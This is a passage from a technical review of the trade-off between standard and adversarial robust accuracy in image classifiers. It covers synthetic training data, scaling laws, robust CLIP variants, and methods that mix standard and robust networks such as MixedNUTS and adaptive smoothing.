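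Medi and colleagues did not test standard models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the unevenness comes from robust training. They cite earlier work in which adversarial training seemed to amplify differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points from class to class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes research finding that the differences also grow with the training budget.

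Some of this unevenness may be avoidable. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, one method improves robustness on the worst class while maintaining the average by adjusting the training configuration for each class.

The loss also depends on the condition of the pictures. In an example that Croce and colleagues include with their software, a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly labels 74.4% of pictures in dense artificial fog, while three robust networks correctly label only 22.0% to 38.8%. But robust networks often have higher accuracy than the standard one when averaged over many kinds of damage, including noise and blur. One robust network has 85.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 76.8% on damaged ones, compared with 94.8% and 73.5% for the standard network. For an application with many poor-quality pictures, the difference on clean ones may therefore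 overstate the loss from using a robust network.

### Stronger models outside the leaderboard

The newest robust model in *VanillaBench* dates from 2024, and RobustBench lacks at least one much stronger model from that year. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter network on a dataset of more than a billion web images. Their method, AdvXL, limits computation by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. On ImageNet, the network has 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

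AdvXL's standard accuracy is 5 points higher than the RobustBench leader's, and its robust accuracy is 11 points higher. Bunzel reports that no robust ImageNet model reaches the median standard accuracy of 82.6%, but AdvXL exceeds it. The leaderboard's gap was therefore not a limit on what a robust model can achieve. AdvXL is still 7 points below the best standard model, but a better method or more data could shrink this gap too.

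OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it can handle a new dataset without further training. It has almost no robustness to adversarial examples, and researchers usually try to add some by fine-tuning the trained model on such examples.

Fine-tuning can preserve accuracy on one dataset while reducing it on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared several such models with ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start on web images. ImageNet-A in the table is a collection of unusually difficult photographs, and the robust accuracies are for a budget of 4/255:

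| Model | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet-A, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.5% | not reported | 70.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, larger pictures | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% |
| OpenCLIP (standard, other training data) | 72.8% | not reported | 46.5% |
| TeCoA (fine-tuned for robustness) | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| FARE (fine-tuned for robustness) | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

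TeCoA is more accurate on ImageNet than the CLIP model it started from because it was fine-tuned on labeled ImageNet pictures. But it lost more than half of its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a loss that testing only on ImageNet would not have shown.

ΔCLIP is 1.8 points less accurate on ImageNet than the better of OpenAI's two models, and Wang, Xie and colleagues say its robustness comes with "little-to-no" loss of accuracy. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of robust training alone. The training data could also explain much of ΔCLIP's lower accuracy on ImageNet-A, because OpenCLIP, which has no robust training, scores about the same there.

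Results from 2026 also vary widely with the method and the test. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), CLIP averages 62.03% standard accuracy over 14 datasets, and FARE, a robust version of CLIP, averages 59.45%, a loss of 2.6 points. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), four robust versions of CLIP average between 37% and 48% over 16 datasets. On one of those datasets, a set of satellite images in ten classes, they score 12% to 22%, while guessing would give 10%.

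Earlier versions lost more accuracy than their robustness required. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces R-Adapt, whose variants keep an average standard accuracy of 64% to 67%, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier methods. One variant, which needs no additional training, has an average robust accuracy of 48.4%, almost the same as TeCoA's 48.2%, and its standard accuracy is at least 8 points higher.

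## Do more data, synthetic images and larger models close the gap?

More data, synthetic images and larger models have narrowed the gap considerably but have not closed it. Between 2020 and 2024, the standard accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained without outside images rose from about 85% to almost 94%, and their robust accuracy rose by more than 16 points. Most of the earlier accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 therefore came from limited resources, not from the images themselves. The loss is larger on harder datasets, and it is still unclear whether unlimited resources would remove it.

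### From larger networks to synthetic images

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which choices matter. Its best recipe combined TRADES, a running average of the network's parameters during training and a very large network, WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters. It also added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which a standard classifier labelled, as in robust self-training.

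The owners of that collection later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs with synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in small steps. The diffusion model had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues then used several generators and a larger network with 366 million parameters.

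The results on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were as follows. Every row except the last uses WideResNet-70-16:

| Source | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 86.94% | 63.58% |
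| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million synthetic | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Larger networks also improve both standard and robust accuracy. With 100 million synthetic images, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues got 87.35% standard and 58.50% robust accuracy from the small ResNet-18, compared with 88.74% and 66.10% from the larger WideResNet-70-16.

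Adding images does not always improve robust accuracy. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues increased the number of photographs from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy rose from 57.29% to 59.12%, but with a million it fell to 58.89%. They had first picked the photographs that most resembled the CIFAR-10 classes, so the later ones were less relevant.

### Why synthetic images help robust training so much

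Robust training benefits more from extra images than standard training does because it needs more of them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust training can need more data even when a single classifier is both accurate and robust.

A Gaussian example like theirs illustrates the reason. Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let each of 10,000 features have mean y and a standard deviation of 5. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The learner averages y·x over its training examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear rule. For a typical training sample, the accuracies are roughly:

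| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

With one training example, every weight is mostly noise. On an unperturbed input, the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel. But an adversary can push each feature in whichever direction hurts the classifier, so it gains 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the errors accumulate in that sum. Extra examples shrink the errors, which greatly improves robust accuracy but makes no visible difference to standard accuracy.

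Real networks show a similar contrast. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lose only about 5 points between training and test images. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, adversarially without synthetic images, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images reached nearly 60 points. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% about a quarter of the way through training and then fell to 45.29%, an effect known as robust overfitting. With 500,000 or more synthetic images the decline disappeared, and both accuracies improved:

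| Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

The gains from adding images nearly stopped after a million, but only because the network and the length of training were fixed. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised standard accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

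A generator can help even though it has learned only from the same 50,000 images, because it adds variety. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used another network's internal features to find the closest match to each new image among training images, test images and other new images. For blends of two training images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, the closest match was a training image 90% of the time. For images from a diffusion model, it was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time. The diffusion model's images therefore resemble unseen photographs about as closely as they resemble the ones it learned from.

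They also proved that the pictures need not be realistic if the robust classifier has unlimited capacity and three conditions hold: the classifier supplying the labels is right on all realistic images, the generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing something close to any realistic image. To test this, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew extremely blurry pictures from it. Replacing a fifth of each training batch with these pictures raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

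For real networks, the realism of synthetic images matters a good deal. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) measured robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest point the classifier gets wrong. They proved that this average differs between synthetic and real images by at most the smallest average distance the synthetic images of each class would have to move to match the distribution of real images in that class. This holds because moving an input changes its distance from the nearest error by no more than the distance moved.

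They then trained ResNet-18 on a million synthetic images alone. Images from a diffusion model gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% from training on the 50,000 real images. Images from StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, gave only 45.0%, even though StyleGAN had a slightly better Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID, the usual score for image generators, compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is lower when they are more alike. It is therefore an imperfect guide to which images will improve robust accuracy.

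Ordinary training has less to gain from synthetic images than adversarial training does, so adding them narrows the gap in standard accuracy. Ordinary training already generalises well, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues note a widespread belief that synthetic images cannot train ordinary classifiers as well as real ones can.

Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from also training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

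### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such formulas for robust training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They varied the image generator and its number of steps to produce seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 35.5 (worst) to 1.65 (best). Each network saw nearly every image only once, so the fits measure the benefit from new images, not from repeating old ones.

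One of their formulas, for a network with N parameters, D training images and a perfect generator (an FID of zero), is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, with 1/λ = 5. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and dataset grow. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term doesn't shrink with either, so it sets a floor on the loss. Worse images raise that floor, to about 0.56 for the best generator in the study.

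A second fit, which converts loss to accuracy, gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90% with a perfect generator. The same formulas give about 84% with the best real generator.

The fits implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the record network. A network trained only on synthetic images did about as well, with 93.27% and 71.7%.

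Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human robustness, which they put at about 90% based on a small study, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with the methods of 2024. Their own best network had needed just over 10²¹. Reaching the human level would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time running for about 3,000 years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence for the fits is good within the range of the experiments. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two sets of synthetic images not used to fit it, and the networks designed using it broke the record.

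Far outside that range, the three formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues tried give very different predictions. For 10²⁵ operations and images from one of their best generators, the formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which convert to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic formula has no floor on the loss, so it cannot predict a plateau. The other two predict that, with a perfect generator, robust accuracy would level off at about 90% and 87%.

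The figure of 10³⁰ is even less certain, because the predicted curve is almost flat at that point. In the formula above, going from 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations adds less than one point of robust accuracy. A small error in the floor, or in the estimate of human performance, could change the required computation by a factor of a hundred or more. The agreement between the 90% ceiling and the human score could be a coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.

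The floor was also found with one particular method, so it does not establish a limit for every classifier. All the networks were wide residual networks trained with TRADES on a single dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures instead of more computation.

The fits imply very little about standard accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit a separate law for it, and the loss they predict is the ordinary loss plus five times the TRADES penalty. Because the penalty is never negative, a network that reached the predicted floor of 0.48 would have an ordinary loss no higher than that. But a misclassified picture has an ordinary loss of at least 0.69, so this limit guarantees a standard accuracy of only about 31%. The predicted robust accuracy of 90% gives a better bound, since standard accuracy can never be lower than robust accuracy. Robust networks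 passed 90% standard accuracy years ago, so the scaling laws leave open whether standard accuracy would stop at 94% or continue to 99%.

### ImageNet and web-scale training

Synthetic images have helped much less on ImageNet. When Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added 5 million of them to the training data for a 152-layer residual network, standard accuracy rose from 68.74% to 68.78% and robust accuracy, against perturbations of up to 4/255, rose from 44.44% to 45.30%. Sehwag and colleagues gained 0.3 points on each measure with a reduced-size version of ImageNet. One likely reason is that ImageNet already has over a million training images, so 5 million more is a far smaller relative increase than CIFAR-10 received. Generating convincing images of a thousand classes is also harder than generating them for ten.

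Better architectures and training recipes narrowed the gap more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) started from normally trained networks, used heavy data augmentation and replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with several small convolutions. Its large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has 77.0% standard accuracy and 57.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary ConvNeXt of that size, also trained only on ImageNet, has about 84.3% standard accuracy. The two networks are closely matched, and the gap in standard accuracy is about 7 points.

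Training on web images raised both standard and robust accuracy again. AdvXL's standard accuracy of 83.9% nearly matches that of the ordinary ConvNeXt, but the two networks learned from different data. A fair comparison would require a standard network of AdvXL's size trained on the same web images, and that network would probably be more accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt too.

The same difficulty affects the robust vision-language model ΔCLIP. Fine-tuned models such as FARE are easier to compare with their standard versions because they start from the standard model's parameters. FARE loses only 2.6 points on average, but this is partly because it gains little robustness. On ImageNet, it is far less robust than ΔCLIP.

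### When adversarial examples raise standard accuracy

In some experiments, training on adversarial examples makes networks more accurate on ordinary pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) reported this for CIFAR-10, where the network trained without adversarial examples was 90.79% accurate. Today's best networks have far less room for improvement, so this result is only weak evidence that adversarial training would make them more accurate too.

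A stronger case is AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They argued that ordinary and adversarial pictures produce different statistics inside a network, and that using one set of batch normalisation layers for both does harm. AdvProp therefore sends adversarial pictures through a second set of these layers, but shares all other parameters between the two kinds of picture. After training, the network classifies ordinary pictures using only the first set.

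AdvProp raised standard accuracy on ImageNet, and larger networks benefited more. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, rose by 0.7 points to 85.2%. A slightly larger version trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% without extra data, beating a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

AdvProp shows that adversarial examples contain information that helps with ordinary pictures, so the accuracy lost in normal adversarial training does not come simply from training on them. But AdvProp aimed for standard accuracy, and its finished network uses the normalisation layers that handled only ordinary pictures, so it is not an example of a robust classifier that avoids the trade-off. Waseda and colleagues used separate normalisation for a network that did have to be robust, and recovered several points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not all of the loss.

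### Changing only a few parameters

Another approach starts with an accurate network and changes as little of it as possible. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and measured which parameters receive the largest gradients during adversarial training. The top 5% received 67.7% of the total. Their method, SAFT, finds these parameters in one pass through the training set, then trains them adversarially and freezes the rest.

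The results for a transformer with 85 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, all parameters | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| TRADES, all parameters | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| SAFT with TRADES | 87.00% | 41.04% |

SAFT, which freezes 95% of the parameters, had lower standard accuracy than full adversarial training in most of the experiments, including those on CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. If adversarial training lost accuracy by needlessly changing those parameters, freezing them should have preserved it. With TRADES, SAFT did slightly better but was still 9 points below the ordinary network. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the trade-off remains. SAFT's clearer advantage is that it needs less memory.

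A further test suggests that robustness and standard accuracy are hard to separate because the parameters that matter most for robustness also matter for ordinary classification. Setting the 5% of parameters with the largest adversarial gradients to zero in a fully trained robust network cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, but it also cut standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% did little damage to either.

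All these transformers had been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, yet they are less robust than the 2020 network trained only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the architectures and training schedules differ, but it suggests that extra images help robustness mainly when they are used in adversarial training.

### Do both accuracies keep rising together?

Robustness and accuracy have so far risen together in the leading robust models. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks average 5.9 points less standard accuracy than the best standard model, while all 98 robust models average 12.0 points less. On ImageNet, the gaps are 13.1 and 17.9 points. The most robust models are therefore more accurate than the average robust model, largely because their developers used more data and larger networks.

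With fixed resources, the trade-off is still there. Wang, Pang and colleagues varied the weight on robustness in TRADES while training WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images:

| 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Between 2 and 5, each point gained in robust accuracy comes with a loss of about 1.3 points in standard accuracy. Beyond 5, standard accuracy keeps falling and robustness no longer improves. More data moved the whole curve upwards without flattening it.

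The most informative comparison is between models with roughly equal robustness. In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues reached 62.80% robust accuracy and 89.48% standard accuracy with the same type of network and 500,000 extra photographs. The model in the first row above has nearly the same robustness and 3 points more standard accuracy. An ordinary network of this type has a standard accuracy of about 95% to 96%, so the loss in standard accuracy at this level of robustness fell by roughly half in three years.

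It is harder to judge whether the loss in standard accuracy is shrinking towards zero. The 2023 record improved standard accuracy by 4.5 points over the 2021 one, but the 2024 record added only 0.4, while robust accuracy rose by another 3. Standard accuracy could be starting to level off at about 94%, below the 96.4% that Raghunathan and colleagues reached with ordinary self-training. It may also have risen so little because the researchers chose their settings to maximise robust accuracy, and they could have given up some of that 3-point gain for better standard accuracy.

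A better experiment would scale standard and robust networks together on the same images and compare them at a fixed level of robustness. Even that might not settle the question soon. If the gap shrinks as slowly as the losses in the scaling laws, each halving would take about twenty times as many images. A gap that eventually vanishes would then look much the same as one that levels off at a point or two in any experiment researchers could realistically run.

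## Can combining a standard and a robust classifier recover the lost accuracy?

Combining a standard and a robust classifier recovers part of the lost accuracy. In experiments on three datasets, one mixture recovered between a third and a half of the gap in standard accuracy between its two components and lost about one percentage point of robust accuracy. Neither network needs retraining, but both have to run on every image.

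### Averaging the outputs

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, start from two trained networks. For each class i, the standard network gives a probability gᵢ(x) and the robust network gives hᵢ(x). The mixture predicts the class with the highest value of

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x),

where α is the weight on the robust network.

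A network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging the raw scores is risky because they have no upper limit. Suppose an attack makes the standard network score a wrong class 30 above the true one, while the robust network scores the true class 3 above the wrong one. With α = 0.6, the wrong class wins by 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 3 = 10.2. If the mixture averages probabilities instead, the standard network can add at most 1 − α = 0.4 to any class. In tests with two ResNet-18 networks, averaging probabilities also gave a better balance of standard and robust accuracy than averaging raw scores.

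This limit on the standard network's influence leads to a guarantee. Let y be the robust network's answer for a picture, i any other class, and x′ any input the adversary can reach. The mixture's lead of y over i is

(1 − α)[g_y(x′) − gᵢ(x′)] + α[h_y(x′) − hᵢ(x′)].

The first bracket is never below −1, so the lead is positive whenever

h_y(x′) − hᵢ(x′) > (1 − α)/α.

The robust network's margin is the lead of its top class over the runner-up. If that margin exceeds (1 − α)/α everywhere within the budget, nothing the standard network does can change the mixture's answer. The guarantee needs an α of at least 1/2, because a smaller α puts the threshold above 1, the largest possible margin. With α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.667. Here are two examples:

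| Picture | Network | True class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Robust | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Attacked | Standard | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked | Mixture | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Unmodified | Robust | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Unmodified | Standard | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unmodified | Mixture | 0.636 | 0.304 |

In the first example, the robust network's margin is 0.75, so the mixture is still correct even though the standard network predicts the wrong class with full confidence. In the second, the robust network is wrong by only 0.10, and the standard network corrects the error.

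To prove that a mixture is robust, one has to prove that the margin stays large. Suppose each of the robust network's probabilities changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, and its margin at the original picture is m. The margin then shrinks by at most 2L per unit, so the mixture's answer is safe up to a distance of

[m − (1 − α)/α] / 2L.

The robust network alone is safe up to a distance of m/2L. When m = 0.9, the mixture is safe up to only about a quarter of that distance with α = 0.6, and 88% of it with α = 0.9. Adversarially trained networks usually have no useful proven value of L, so most of the evidence for mixtures that contain them comes from testing them with attacks.

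### Why the robust network's confidence matters

The same threshold, (1 − α)/α, determines which of the robust network's mistakes the mixture corrects. If the standard network assigns probability 1 to the true class, the mixture corrects a mistake when the robust network's margin is below the threshold. The ideal robust network therefore has large margins when it is right under attack and small ones when it is wrong on unmodified pictures.

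Real robust networks roughly fit this description. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, measured the average margins of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy | Margin when right | Margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unmodified | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard | Attacked with PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
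| Robust | Unmodified | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust | Attacked with PGD | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The medians are further apart than the averages. The robust network's median margin was 0.933 when it was right under attack and 0.378 when it was wrong on unmodified pictures. So with α = 0.6, most of its correct answers under attack are above the threshold and most of its mistakes on unmodified pictures are below it. The standard network, by contrast, is most confident when an attack has fooled it.

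Raising α lowers the threshold, which preserves more robustness but corrects fewer mistakes. α sets the balance between standard and robust accuracy, as 1/λ does in TRADES, but changing α does not require training a new network.

Bai and colleagues mixed a TRADES network trained with 1/λ = 6 and a standard network of the same design. The mixture could reach about 92.5% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy under PGD, well above what TRADES networks with intermediate values of 1/λ achieved. However, a single network can sometimes do as well. Instance adaptive adversarial training, which varies the perturbation budget from image to image during training, produced a network with 89.19% standard and 53.73% robust accuracy, which the mixture matched but did not beat.

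### A weight that depends on the picture

The better network varies from picture to picture, and a fixed weight cannot adjust for this. The standard network is usually better on unmodified pictures. It is also better on pictures altered to fool only the robust network, because those alterations often don't change the standard network's answer.

Bai and colleagues proved that if no point is within ε of two inputs with different labels, there is a weight function α(x) that makes the mixture right whenever either network is. The proof sets α to 0 where the standard network is right and to 1 everywhere else. This rule requires already knowing the correct label, so the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a function.

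Bai and colleagues' practical method, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network to choose α from the internal features of the other two, whose parameters stay fixed. An adversary can now attack the choice of α as well, because lowering it gives more weight to the easily fooled standard network. Earlier researchers had defeated a similar detector of adversarial examples by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the third network on attacks that were also designed to lower α.

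They tested three versions on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The robust network in these mixtures has 69.17% standard accuracy and 36.98% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the standard network has 91.38% and 0%. In the table, a "partial" PGD attack cannot use the third network's gradients and a "full" one can:

| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy | Partial PGD | Full PGD | AutoAttack |
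|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| Full PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

The first version looks almost as robust as its robust component under the attack it was trained on, but it is 13 points worse under AutoAttack. The third gains almost 12 points of standard accuracy over the robust network and loses only 4 points of robust accuracy. An extra attack aimed at α barely lowered its robust accuracy, to 32.80%. A new kind of attack might still reveal a larger loss of robustness in the third version, as AutoAttack did in the first. A mixture with a fixed α avoids this particular weakness.

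### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, returned to a fixed weight and instead exaggerated the differences in the robust network's confidence. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the others. When an attack fools this network, it is already almost certain of the wrong class, so the adversary gains little.
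2. Rescale the robust network's raw scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, add a constant c, push low scores towards zero, raise the results to a power p while keeping their signs, and multiply them by s.
3. Convert the new scores into probabilities and average them with the standard network's output.

The power in step 2 widens large leads much more than small ones. For example, suppose the top two scores are 2 and 1 for one picture and 1.2 and 1.1 for another. The leads are 1 and 0.1, so the first is 10 times the second. Raising the scores to the fourth power changes the leads to 15 and 0.61, so the first is about 25 times the second.

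A search using 1,000 pictures tries 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each combination, it chooses the α at which 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack (99% for ImageNet) stay above the threshold. It then selects the combination with the fewest mistakes above the threshold on unmodified pictures. The search takes seconds on a laptop, after one to three hours of attacks on a graphics processor.

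The chosen weights on the robust network were 0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet. The standard network can therefore change the answer only when the robust network's transformed margin is very small, below about 0.014 on CIFAR-100 and even less on the other two datasets.

The table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets:

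| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | MixedNUTS | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 95.23% / 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | not reported |

MixedNUTS recovered 37% of the difference in standard accuracy between the robust and standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, 49% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. Adaptive smoothing recovered more on CIFAR-100 but lost about 4 points of robustness. On CIFAR-10, it used a different robust network, with 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, the mixture that came closest to the best standard CIFAR-10 model is listed as MixedNUTS, but its accuracy there matches that of adaptive smoothing.

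### Attacking the mixture

An ordinary gradient attack could make MixedNUTS look more robust than it is. The method first turns the standard network's output into ones and zeros, which do not change under tiny perturbations and so provide no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute that uses the standard network's original probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation of the robust network's scores. Their version of AutoAttack follows the substitute's gradients but counts an attack as successful only if the real mixture gives a wrong answer.

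Without the bypass, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and the gradient-free Square Attack fooled the mixture on 12 pictures that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, Square Attack found no additional pictures, which is good evidence against gradient masking.

The margins the method relies on are also only estimates, because a stronger attack might find smaller ones. If the estimates were exact and held for all test pictures, the method would guarantee robust accuracy equal to 98.5% or 99% of the robust network's. The measured values were 0.2 to 0.5 points below that, so the estimates were slightly too high.

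### The cost of running two networks

The mixture needs the memory and computation of both networks. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 500 million parameters, compared with 267 million for its robust component, and needs 25% more computation per image. It needs 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet.

Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network as large as their mixture on CIFAR-10 and found no improvement over a smaller TRADES network. But they kept the original training settings, which they say were probably unsuitable for the larger network. Other researchers have improved both standard and robust accuracy with larger networks and more data, so this comparison does not settle whether one larger robust network would use the same resources better than a mixture. The mixture's clearer advantage is that its owner can replace either component when a better one appears.

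### Choosing a network at random

Another way to combine classifiers is to pick one at random for each picture. The adversary may know the classifiers and their probabilities, but not which one will be picked. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture with a better worst-case guarantee, if the adversary incurs a small penalty for altering pictures. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies randomized classifiers without this penalty.

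On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' method had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced this gain to a weak attack. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss, which can point between the two networks' decision boundaries, so the perturbed input crosses neither.

For example, suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.9 away from an input, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Moving the input diagonally brings it only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so both classifiers are still correct. Moving it straight towards one boundary crosses that boundary and fools the pair half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that targets the networks one after another. Under this attack, random pairs were less robust than a single adversarially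 trained network for all five CIFAR-10 architectures they compared.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also used the stronger attack in training. This made the random pair much more accurate on unmodified pictures than training on a weaker attack did, but much less robust on test pictures.

Choosing between the networks at random also ignores how confident each one is. Using each of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the MixedNUTS experiment half the time would give an average standard accuracy of 83.3%, about the same as MixedNUTS. But if the adversary can fool both networks at once whenever it can fool the robust one, robust accuracy would be 21.3%, about half that of MixedNUTS.

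### Averaging parameters and other variants

Averaging the networks' parameters produces a single network, so classifying a picture takes no extra computation. The networks must be similar, because otherwise the same parameter may serve a different purpose in each. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore starts from one robust network and fine-tunes copies of it for different goals, including ordinary accuracy and resistance to several kinds of attack. The copies remain similar enough to average, and adjusting each copy's share of the average shifts the balance between the goals. Unlike MixedNUTS, the method cannot simply add the best standard network available, because that network usually has a different architecture.

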